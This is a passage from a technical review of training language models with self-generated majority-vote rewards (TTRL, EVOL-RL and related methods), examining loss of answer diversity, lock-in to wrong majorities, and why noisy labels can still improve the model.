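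Zhou and colleagues also looked at MATH-500 problems on which the 4B model's majority answer was wrong. Over 180 steps of training on MATH-500, the fraction of these problems with at least one correct minority answer fell from 46.6% to 34.4%. Some of this fall could come from the easiest problems leaving the group as their majority answers became correct. The model's pass@16 on MATH-500 barely changed over the same steps, from 88.3% to 88.0%, but it is 83.2% in the main results for the same model and training set. The size of the drop in pass@16 seems to depend on the checkpoint or the evaluation.

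The effect was weaker in some other settings. After training on the MATH training set, the 8B model's pass@4 fell by less than a point on two broad reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and was nearly unchanged on a third. For a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 80.8% to 86.2% after 30 steps of TTRL on those problems, and pass@16 on AIME 2025 barely changed. Narrowing therefore need not reduce pass@16 early in training, at least for a strong model, but the run was too short to show whether the gain would last.

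The Self-Consistency baseline, for which Zhou and colleagues cite the 2022 fine-tuning method, also lost less than TTRL. With the 4B model and the MATH training set, it raised pass@1 by an average of 5.3 points and left average pass@16 unchanged. If this baseline used ordinary fine-tuning, it may have lost less partly because fine-tuning does not directly penalise the losing answers, but one model and one training set are too little evidence to settle that.

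### Keeping more variety during training

Zhou and colleagues tried to preserve variety with a method called EVOL-RL. It still uses the majority vote to decide which samples are better, but it also rewards samples whose reasoning differs from the rest. A separate model turns each sample's reasoning into a vector, and a program scores novelty by comparing these vectors. Samples with the majority answer get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and valid samples with any other answer get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more novel reasoning gets a higher reward.

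The two ranges do not overlap, so novelty cannot outweigh the vote. On the 7–5–4 question, even the least original solution ending in 72 would receive a higher reward than the most original one ending in 84. Novelty can only reduce the penalty for a correct minority solution. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for token entropy and allows larger increases in the probability of well-rewarded samples than GRPO normally does.

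On average over the same 30 combinations, EVOL-RL scored 5.3 points higher than TTRL on pass@1 and 11.8 points higher on pass@16. Its pass@16 was also 6.6 points higher than the untrained models', so training on majority votes does not have to reduce pass@16.

How much each part of EVOL-RL helped depended on the training set. When the 4B model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut its pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus cut its pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 27.8%, while removing the novelty reward cut it only to 37.4%.

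Longer reasoning may explain part of EVOL-RL's improvement. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, its average solution grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488. Over the same steps, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with a correct minority answer rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL and fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL. Greater variety could explain the rise under EVOL-RL, but so could longer reasoning that helps the model solve more problems.

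In *ETTRL*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) focused on the start of training, when votes are most split. In their TTRL run on AIME 2024, the average vote share rose from about 10% to 70%. GRPO gives each majority sample an advantage of +3 when the share is 10%, compared with +0.65 at 70%, so each rewarded sample gets the largest boost when the label is least reliable.

One of their remedies limits every advantage to between −2 and +2. By the formula above, this weakens the boost to majority samples only when the majority's vote share is below 20%, and the penalty on dissenting samples only when that share is above 80%. It would not change the advantages for the 7–5–4 question. With this limit, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% with TTRL, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.5%, compared with 10.0%.

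Liu and colleagues also changed how the model generates samples. It writes 12 solutions, finds the two most uncertain tokens in each, and writes two new continuations from each of those tokens. This produces 60 samples with about 60% of the tokens that separate solutions would need. The change raised Llama's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 16.9% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 63.7% to 59.5%. Samples that share an opening can also share a mistake, so their votes are less independent than those of separate samples.

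Liu and colleagues report only pass@1, so these results do not show whether either change preserves variety. Their TTRL scores for the Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models are also identical to those Zuo and colleagues published, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than from new runs under the same conditions.

### How much gold labels narrow the answers too

Training with gold labels also moves a model towards one answer per question, because samples that become correct also come to agree with one another. If the gold label set the rewards on the 7–5–4 question, the same formula with β = 1 would take the correct answer from 0.31 to 0.55, then 0.77 and 0.90. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the average vote share rose almost as high in their gold-label run as in their majority-vote run, although the gold-label reward did not directly encourage agreement.

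The two rewards differ only on questions where the majority answer is wrong, so the extra narrowing that voting directly causes is towards those wrong answers. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, this can also affect its answers to other questions.

Ye and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models, each trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks. The value of k ranges from 4 to 16, depending on the benchmark.

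| Model | Measure | Before | Gold labels | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | pass@1 | 27.3 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| | pass@k | 49.6 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| | pass@k | 46.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 29.7 | 48.4 | 43.1 |
| | pass@k | 56.8 | 62.5 | 61.5 |

Majority voting left pass@k 1.0 to 3.3 points below gold-label training. For the two Qwen models, the gap in pass@1 was even larger, so lower accuracy can explain the difference in pass@k without any extra narrowing. The evidence for extra narrowing is clearer for Llama. Its pass@1 was almost the same with either reward, but its pass@k fell by 0.8 points with gold labels and 4.1 with majority voting, so voting accounts for about three points of the loss.

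Pass@k improved for both Qwen models under majority voting, in contrast to most of Zhou and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that, for runs that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues used labelled validation problems to pick the best checkpoint, which avoids the most heavily narrowed models. The differences are also small compared with the noise, since solving one extra AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points.

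The difference was larger on newer competition problems, published after Qwen2.5-7B. On 93 problems from AIME 2026 and two years of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, the gold-label model solved 14 at least once in 16 attempts, and the majority-vote model solved six. Average pass@1 was 4.2% for the gold-label model and 2.2% for the majority-vote model. Because the majority-vote model was worse on both measures and so few problems were solved, it is hard to tell whether its range of answers had narrowed or it was only less accurate.

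Zhou and colleagues also added EVOL-RL's novelty reward, entropy bonus and looser update limit to gold-label training. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training set, this raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025. The corresponding gains over TTRL were 24.4 and 11.3. Ordinary gold-label training thus also leaves much room for more variety, but the comparison suggests that voting reduces variety further, by a lot on AIME 2024 and only a little on AIME 2025.

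### When narrowing is the aim

If a question has one correct answer and the majority is right, the ideal model gives that answer every time. The other answers are mistakes, so losing them does no harm. On this view, a higher pass@1 justifies a lower pass@16, because most users ask a question once and cannot tell which of 16 answers is correct.

TTRL's results give this reply some support, since single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on MATH-500 than the original model's majority vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found a similar gap even when the original models' majority votes used 1,024 samples. Those votes scored 37.3% for the 1.5B version and 50.8% for the 7B version, 11.6 and 17.3 points below single samples after training. The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores match those Zuo and colleagues reported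 for AMC.

The reply is weaker where the majority is wrong or where the user can check answers, for example by running automatic tests on a program. After the 4B model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its expected score on them rose from three to five for a user who takes a single answer per problem. But the number of problems solved fell from about ten to five for a user who can test 16 answers to each.

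Even when the majority answer is correct, training can needlessly reduce the variety of solutions. A reward for the right answer is the same whether the model can use one method or several, so training can drop the alternatives without lowering the model's score. Zhou and colleagues add a bonus for differences between solutions. They prove that, in a simplified setting where the reward correctly identifies which solutions are correct, a small enough bonus makes the best model use every correct method while still giving only correct solutions.

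They also looked for this effect in EVOL-RL's solutions to AIME 2024 problems. A larger language model judged that 22.2% of pairs of correct solutions used different approaches, up from 11.1% before training. Only 51 pairs used different approaches after training and 25 before, so the evidence for an increase is tentative.

Variety also affects the quality of later labels, since the majority answer can only be one the model still produces. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, the accuracy of TTRL's 16-sample vote rose early and then levelled off, while EVOL-RL's continued to rise.

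## How a wrong majority becomes permanent

Early in training, the vote on a split question can change from one step to the next, and the convergence theorem applies only once the vote has stopped changing. A wrong majority becomes permanent later, when nearly all samples for the question give the same answer and further training no longer changes it.

Once a wrong answer dominates the vote, the model has almost no chance of recovering the correct one. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, the correct answer has the other 0.05, and each vote uses eight samples. In about 66% of votes, all eight samples give the wrong answer, so the question has no effect on the model. In nearly all the other votes, the correct answer appears once or twice and loses, and training makes it even less likely. The correct answer wins about one vote in 5,000, and a single win changes the model only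 slightly.

### Following each problem through training

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks individual problems through TTRL runs on three models. The researchers compared the model's accuracy on each problem near the start and end of training. They called a problem "always right" if accuracy stayed high throughout, "learned" if it rose from near zero to at least 50%, and "degraded" if it started at 50% or more and dropped by over 20 points.

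Overall, 44.5% of the problems were always right, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% were degraded, so degraded problems outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. The researchers concluded that TTRL mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, while doing lasting damage to its performance on others. The table gives the results on MATH-500 in percent.

| Model | Always right | Learned | Degraded | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
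| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

The 31-to-1 ratio comes mainly from one small model, Llama, on one benchmark, MATH-500. The overall figures cover 1,590 combinations of model and problem, drawn from MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The percentages imply that about 343 of these were degraded, of which 269 were Llama's MATH-500 problems.

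The damage also depended on how hard the benchmark was for the model. Llama lost 12.0% of the AMC problems but only one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, where it had few correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5-7B lost only one AMC problem. The researchers found the worst damage where a model could solve many problems but still produced plausible wrong answers that could win the vote.

### Are "learned" and "degraded" comparable?

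The definitions make it easier for a problem to count as degraded than as learned. Initial accuracy is the average over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and final accuracy is the average over the last five. A learned problem starts below 0.15 and finishes at 0.5 or higher, a gain of more than 35 percentage points. A degraded problem starts at 0.5 or higher and loses more than 20 percentage points.

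A problem that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 is therefore classed as "marginal stable" rather than "learned", and the paper describes the marginal stable group as showing no significant change. A problem that drops from 0.75 to 0.54 is classed as "degraded", even though the correct answer still has a majority. The groups also overlap, although the paper calls them mutually exclusive. A drop from 0.9 to 0.65, for example, meets the conditions for both "always right" and "degraded".

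The paper probably counts some early learning as prior ability too. According to the paper, Qwen3-4B started with an accuracy of at least 0.7 on 74.4% of MATH-500 problems. But the untrained model's average accuracy was 52.9%, so this is possible only if it scored almost exactly 0.7 on nearly all of those problems and failed nearly all the others. More likely, the first three checkpoints already include gains from training.

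Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 36 points. The learned group contains 0.4% of the problems, so it accounts for at most 0.4 points of that rise. The ratio of degraded to learned problems is therefore a poor way to compare harm and benefit.

However, uneven definitions do not explain Llama's result. Its degraded problems lost 63 points on average, far more than the 20 needed to count as degraded. Only about 0.4% of its MATH-500 problems were marginal stable, so that group cannot contain many uncounted gains.

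Llama's average accuracy is harder to reconcile with these losses, because the paper reports that pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Losing 63 points on 53.8% of the problems lowers the average by about 34 points, and no other group gained enough to make up for it. The two results therefore cannot describe the same checkpoint. The 52.1% may come from an earlier one, before most of the losses occurred, although the paper does not specify this.

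If so, the average did not hide the damage, as the researchers argue, because accuracy measured at the end of the run would have shown a large drop. The model may have collapsed as a whole instead of locking into hundreds of separate wrong answers, since only 14 of the 500 problems were still in the always-right group by the end. The run made 30 passes over MATH-500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues used for TTRL, so the model had more time to go wrong.

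### The window before lock-in

The same researchers tracked how votes settle using the flip rate, which can be calculated without gold labels. For a whole dataset, it is the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a single problem, it is the fraction of recent steps, usually the last five, at which the majority answer changed. If six successive votes on the 7–5–4 question gave 72, 84, 72, 72, 84 and 84, the majority answer changed at three of five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6.

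In the tracked runs, the flip rate rose early and fell as the votes settled. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama had lost by the end of training or had never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. It made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had fallen.

The researchers call this early period the Correct-Answer Extinction Window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. By definition, the correct answer had at least half the samples on the degraded problems at the first few checkpoints. Across the three models, a wrong answer already had at least half on about 70% of these problems during the early phase of training.

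The flip rate fell before pass@1 did, so it could give an early warning, and the paper's TTRL-Guard method uses it to decide when to weaken updates. But a falling flip rate shows only that the votes are settling, not whether the answer is right. It also falls when the correct answer wins, and it can be low from the start if a wrong answer always had a strong majority.

The paper treats a wrong answer as irreversible once it has more than half the samples. Its evidence is that degraded problems rarely recovered, but it gives no recovery rate. A wrong answer above one half can also lose a later vote. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins about one in five votes when each vote uses 64 samples. Recovery becomes less likely as the gap widens, but no single vote share makes it impossible.

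### Problems trained alone

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, which removed the influence of updates for other problems. Each run made 100 passes over a single problem, with eight samples per pass.

In this experiment, the researchers based each sample's reward on the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens, not on a vote. Text that was more predictable to the model therefore received a higher reward, which the paper calls an entropy reward. The researchers then checked whether the model's greedy answer was correct.

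The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was correct. On the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct while the greedy answer was still wrong. On the one that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and wrong.

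Majority voting could also correct a greedy answer this way, because the greedy answer is not always the most common one among the samples. But the entropy reward depends on a sample's wording, so two samples with the same final answer can earn different rewards, while a vote counts them equally. The rate of three changes in 25 therefore doesn't estimate how often majority voting changes an answer. Even for the entropy reward, so few problems are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

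There was even less change in the paper's experiments with majority voting. In the four single-problem runs that tested the convergence theorem, the majority answer never changed. In another run, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems together, choosing ones where the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. Training used only eight samples per vote, so the correct answer could still win by chance, and in a few early steps it did on one or two problems. After the first 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, although accuracy on other problems improved.

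Self-training can also correct a wrong majority. In Zuo and colleagues' MATH-500 run, majority-vote accuracy rose 19 points, so at least 94 of the 500 majority answers changed from wrong to right. Whether a wrong majority is corrected depends partly on the size of the wrong answer's lead and on the other questions in the training set.

### A race decided by sampling noise

Hwang and colleagues calculated how likely each answer is to win a question, using only what can be measured before training. They studied questions that the model answers with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A near-tied question develops as follows:

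1. The model samples a small group of answers, and luck largely decides which of the two leading answers gets more votes.
2. The update raises the logit (the score) of the answer that won and lowers the others.
3. That answer is now slightly more likely to win the next vote, although a lucky vote for its rival can still reverse the lead.
4. Once the lead is too large for luck to reverse, further updates widen it until one answer has nearly all the probability.

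If each answer has its own separate logit, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ(ζ₀ / (σ̄·√η))

Here ζ₀ is the starting gap between the two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The effective step size η is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly the model's weights affect this gap. The constant σ̄ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, with early votes counting more because a lead gained early has longer to grow. Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds x.

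The runner-up therefore wins if the accumulated noise exceeds the starting gap. Its chance of winning depends only on how large the gap is relative to the typical noise, σ̄·√η.

| Starting gap, as a multiple of the typical noise | Runner-up's chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |

Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up question that has ten options and two close leaders. With eight samples per vote, an effective step size of 0.02, and a starting gap about half as large as the typical noise, the runner-up won 30% of simulated runs, as the formula predicts. In 90% of the runs, the lead last changed hands long before a typical run reached lock-in.

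The formula is exact only in the limit of very small steps, but it works well for larger ones. For two answers and a gap equal to the typical noise, it gives 15.9%, while the exact chance is 15.7% at a step size of 0.1 and 14.3% at a step size of 1. If more than two answers start close together, each in effect gets its own random boost, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Steps that make training steadier also favour the leading answer, even when it is wrong. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the noise, which would reduce a runner-up's chance of winning from 31% to 16%. Taking more samples per vote also reduces the noise. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions where the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right. The correct answer won 19% of runs with four samples per vote, 15% with eight or 16, and 12% with 32.

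### How shared weights shift the balance

In a real network, the same weights produce all the logits, so an update that lowers a trailing answer's logit also changes the logits of the two leaders, usually by different amounts. The leader more closely tied to the trailing answers falls with them, so an exact tie no longer gives the two leaders equal chances.

In one simulated example with three answers, the third answer started with a probability of 20%. The other two were equally likely to win when the leader's starting probability was about 9% higher than the runner-up's, at roughly 42% to 38%. With any smaller lead, the runner-up was more likely to win.

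Hwang and colleagues correct the formula by adding a shift, B:

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ((ζ₀ + B) / (σ̄ₖ·√η))

B helps the leader when it is positive and the runner-up when it is negative. σ̄ₖ is the noise constant recalculated for shared weights. Both are calculated from the starting logits and a measurement of how changing one answer's logit would affect the others.

Without the correction, the formula's predictions for real models were badly overconfident, and fitting the results required inflating the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. When the learning rate falls, the noise shrinks but the shift stays the same size, so with small steps the outcome depends almost entirely on which side of the balance point the question starts on.

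### Predictions for real models

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They chose 500 ten-option questions for each of three models and trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In the main experiments, each run trained on one question until an answer letter reached a probability of 95%.

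Before each run, they measured the effect of the shared weights and simulated the race 2,000 times to predict the chance that the leader would win. They compared these predictions with those of a logistic regression that used the starting gap, the largest probability and the answer entropy, and was fitted to the actual outcomes. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

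| Model | Prediction before training | Regression fitted to outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The simulations did better than the regression on all three models, even though the regression was fitted to the results. The corrected formula was nearly as accurate as the simulations on problems where two answers competed. But the predicted probabilities are not reliable as exact odds, because they were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for Qwen2.5-7B.

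A third answer sometimes catches up with the two leaders, and the formula does not cover this. A check before training flagged such cases, which made up 0.5% to 14% of runs, depending on the group. Among flagged runs with at least three close answers, the third answer won 31% to 61% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues also trained on up to 64 questions together, which is closer to ordinary training. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% without shared training. A question's own update supplied only about 8% of the total push on the gap between its top two answers. Updates from other questions can therefore overturn a leading answer, whether it is right or wrong.

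This may help explain Llama's degraded problems on MATH-500. Accuracy on them fell by an average of 63 points, so on average at least 63% of the model's samples must have been correct before training. A correct majority that large would rarely lose a vote by chance. Updates from other problems, or a general collapse of the model, are more likely causes.

The experiments with 64 questions also provide the best direct evidence that lock-in lasts. Hwang and colleagues trained 14 sets of 64 questions with each of two optimisers for 300 steps. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached 95%, and continued training after that point. No other letter later overtook the leader in any of the 1,792 decided questions, even though training on the other 63 questions in each set was still changing the same weights. Questions decided late had fewer steps left to reverse, so the test does not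 rule out reversals in much longer training.

The experiments are also much simpler than most majority-vote training. The models chose a letter without writing out any reasoning, and the largest had seven billion parameters. Hwang and colleagues left out GRPO's limit on the size of an update and its penalty for drifting from a reference model. The LoRA training changed the models little before each race was settled, which helped the predictions. The researchers also deliberately included many close races, so the share of questions that locked into a wrong answer is a poor guide to the share in ordinary datasets.

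### The 7–5–4 question as a race

The formula cannot give exact odds for the 7–5–4 question, because the model reaches those answers through written reasoning. If the vote shares reflect the model's true probabilities, the wrong answer, 72, starts with a moderate lead, and the correct answer, 84, would win about a quarter of 16-sample votes at first. The same logic suggests that 84 would need several early wins to overtake 72 before the lead grew too large.

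Large updates and few samples per vote would give 84 a better chance against 72. The four answers with one vote each are too far behind to have much chance of winning, but training that makes them less likely could also make 72 or 84 less likely, because all the answers depend on the same weights. In a large training set, updates for other questions could matter more than the votes on this one.

Sixteen samples are also too few to be sure which answer the model is most likely to give, and it may be 84, the correct one. If so, taking more samples per vote would make 84 more likely to win. A trainer without a gold label cannot tell whether more samples would favor the correct answer or the wrong one, and the flip rate would fall the same way whether the model locked into 72 or 84.

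## Why wrong majorities can still improve the model

A model can converge on wrong answers to its training questions and still get better at other questions, as it did in the earlier run on 32 problems with wrong majorities. Neither the convergence theorem nor a similar proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains this, because both cover one question at a time. Wilson and colleagues argue that the whole update matters more, because it combines contributions from many questions and changes weights that all of them share.

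### How little a question's own label matters

Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards would move the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues moved Qwen3-1.7B-Base a small step along one question's gradient and measured how much its output on that question changed. A step along a different question's gradient changed that output more than half as much as the step along the question's own gradient. Because other questions have such a large effect, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output when an update combines 64 questions. With eight questions per update, that share was between 3% and 30% in the three models tested.

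The other questions can therefore outweigh a wrong label. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues examined 76 with a wrong majority. They estimated that the majority-vote update would make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this effect came from other questions, and it was about as strong as the effect of those questions with gold labels.

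The 82% does not cover the hardest questions, because the estimate needs at least one correct sample. The paper's figures imply that none of the 16 samples was correct on another 92 questions in the batch. The 82% also describes only a single very small step, after which a correct answer may be slightly more likely but still far from winning the vote.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold-label update and a part at right angles to it:

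G_vote = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

Here β, called shrinkage, is the fraction of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. E, called misdirection, is the part of the voting update that points in a different direction from the gold update.

For a small example, suppose four questions all have wrong labels, and each contributes one step forward (the gold direction) and two steps sideways. If two of the errors point left and two point right, they cancel:

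(1, 2) + (1, −2) + (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (4, 0)

If all four point left, the total is (4, 8), which is 63° off course.

Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but a model has billions of weights, so unrelated errors are usually nearly at right angles. The length of their sum therefore grows only with the square root of their number, whereas the sum of shared errors grows in direct proportion to their number, as the forward part does. In the next example, every question contributes one step forward, and the 40% with wrong labels each add an error three steps long.

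| Questions per update | Steps forward | Total error if unrelated | Off course by | Total error if shared | Off course by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 25 | 9.5 | 21° | 30 | 50° |
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 11° | 120 | 50° |
| 400 | 400 | 38 | 5° | 480 | 50° |

Wilson and colleagues derive the general rule. If R is the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the gold update, then

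R² = ε · (sₑ² / s²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

B is the number of questions in the update, and ε is the fraction with wrong labels. A single question's error has typical size sₑ, and its gold contribution has typical size s. ρₑ measures how well the errors of different questions line up on average, and ρ measures the same for their gold contributions. R shrinks towards zero as B grows if the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), however common wrong labels are, but it never falls below a fixed floor if the errors share a direction.

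The table assumes that all gold contributions point the same way (ρ = 1). In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ was only about 0.02 on questions with a correct majority, so the part they share starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions per update. Taking more samples per question doesn't help in this way, because it only makes a wrong majority more stable.

### Are the errors of real votes unrelated?

Wilson and colleagues stored the gradient of every sample, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples. They compared the directions of these updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

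Even two gold-label updates do not match if they come from different questions. Their cosine ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model, because much of each update is specific to its questions. The researchers therefore corrected for this sampling noise:

corrected cosine = X / √(Y·Z)

X is the cosine between a majority-vote update and a gold-label update from different questions, Y is the cosine between two gold-label updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013, where values above 1 are possible because of sampling error. The estimates for the Llama models are less precise. The 95% interval for Llama-3.2-3B extends down to 0.92, which would mean an angle of 23°.

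The corrected figure describes the average direction over very many questions, and a single update is less accurate. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote update was about 22° from the gold update at the start of training, 36° at step 10 and 14° at step 20. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for the larger angle at step 10. These angles exclude questions on which the gold label gives every sample the same reward. When the researchers included those questions at the start of training, the misdirection rose from 43% to 75% of the gold update's length, although the corrected cosine was still 0.985.

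They also tested whether the number of errors or their pattern matters more. They started with gold-label rewards for samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some, either at random or by a rule. The rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct samples and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short answers on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
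| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips added noise and shrank the average update without changing its direction. Flipping each reward with probability ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so a 30% flip rate reduces it to 40% of its size. With the same number of flips, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the gold direction.

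A wrong majority changes several rewards on one question together, so measurements of majority-vote errors are more relevant here than results on random flips. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between errors from different questions was 0.0004 or less at the start, about the same as for a random reward. This is plausible in mathematics, where a wrong answer of 72 to one problem usually has little to do with a wrong answer to another. Because the errors are nearly unrelated, they tend to cancel across questions. This effect is separate from the "lucky hit" effect within a single question.

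### Where gold labels still lead

Although the updates were similar, gold labels produced a better model than majority voting. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold-label rewards. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with gold labels. But maj@64 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, and to 84.5% with gold labels.

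Training on voted answers corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside the training data. Among the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of these (20%) became correct after 20 training steps, compared with 7% expected from sampling noise. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. The other 53 wrong majorities stayed wrong, so transfer between problems only partly replaced the missing labels.

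Doubling the number of questions per update did not clearly close the gap with gold labels, so noise within each update is probably not the main cause. More likely, small errors add up over many updates. Over nine steps, errors from different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, which is low but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. The model also gave more weight to wrong majorities as training continued. The gap between its average majority-vote reward and its true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points when training on majority votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 when training on gold labels.

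Both runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps, so the cancellation argument explains early gains better than it predicts the result of training for hundreds of steps.

### Why lock-in can still happen

Wilson and colleagues' training run gave the model little chance to lock in answers to individual questions. The run used 256 questions per step for 26 steps, or 6,656 in total, from a set of about 29,000. The set was large enough to avoid repeats, so a wrong majority on a question could usually affect the model only once.

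By contrast, test-time training on a small benchmark such as AIME 2024 repeats the same problems dozens of times. If the same wrong answer wins the vote each time, the errors point in similar directions and add up across updates. The lasting damage reported in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also came from repeated passes over the same problems.

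A question can still lock in to one answer if it contributes only a little to each update but does so repeatedly. In Hwang and colleagues' sets of 64 questions, every question eventually settled on one answer, although its own updates caused only a small part of the shift toward that answer.

Training on a single problem can help with others, even though the update contains no other questions to cancel its errors. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes six separate runs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each with 100 passes over one MATH-500 problem. The runs used the entropy reward from the previous section, and the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Yet the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to correct.

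Cancellation cannot explain this result, but the training may have made the model favor its most likely answers more strongly in general, which helps where those answers are correct. The two test problems were also unusually easy to correct. They were the same two on which the greedy answer had become correct when the researchers trained the model on each problem alone. The experiment shows that transfer from wrong rewards is possible, but not how common it is.

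### Gains from rewards with no information

Some models improve in mathematics even when the reward does not measure correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Samples that earn a reward | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the gold answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
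| Those with a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only training questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded samples that gave that answer. The model improved by a large margin, which is direct evidence that training on wrong majorities can help. But random rewards worked nearly as well, so most of the gain may not come from the votes.

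These gains were mostly limited to Qwen models, and some Llama and OLMo models got worse. They also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models, the four rewards other than gold labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and gold labels did clearly better.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen2.5-Math models already tended to write Python code in their solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with most of the rewards raised the proportion of solutions containing code to about 90% within 15 steps.

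Making the model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The higher score is close to the model's score in standard evaluations, which supports the concern of Chandak and colleagues that low starting scores inflate reported gains. But code doesn't fully explain the gains, because when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong majority answers only in solutions without Python, the gain on MATH-500 was about the same.

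They suggest two other ways wrong labels can help. Some wrong answers are close to the correct ones, so rewarding them also reinforces mostly sound reasoning. A wrong label can also teach the answer format, because a sample earns a reward only if the program can find its final answer.

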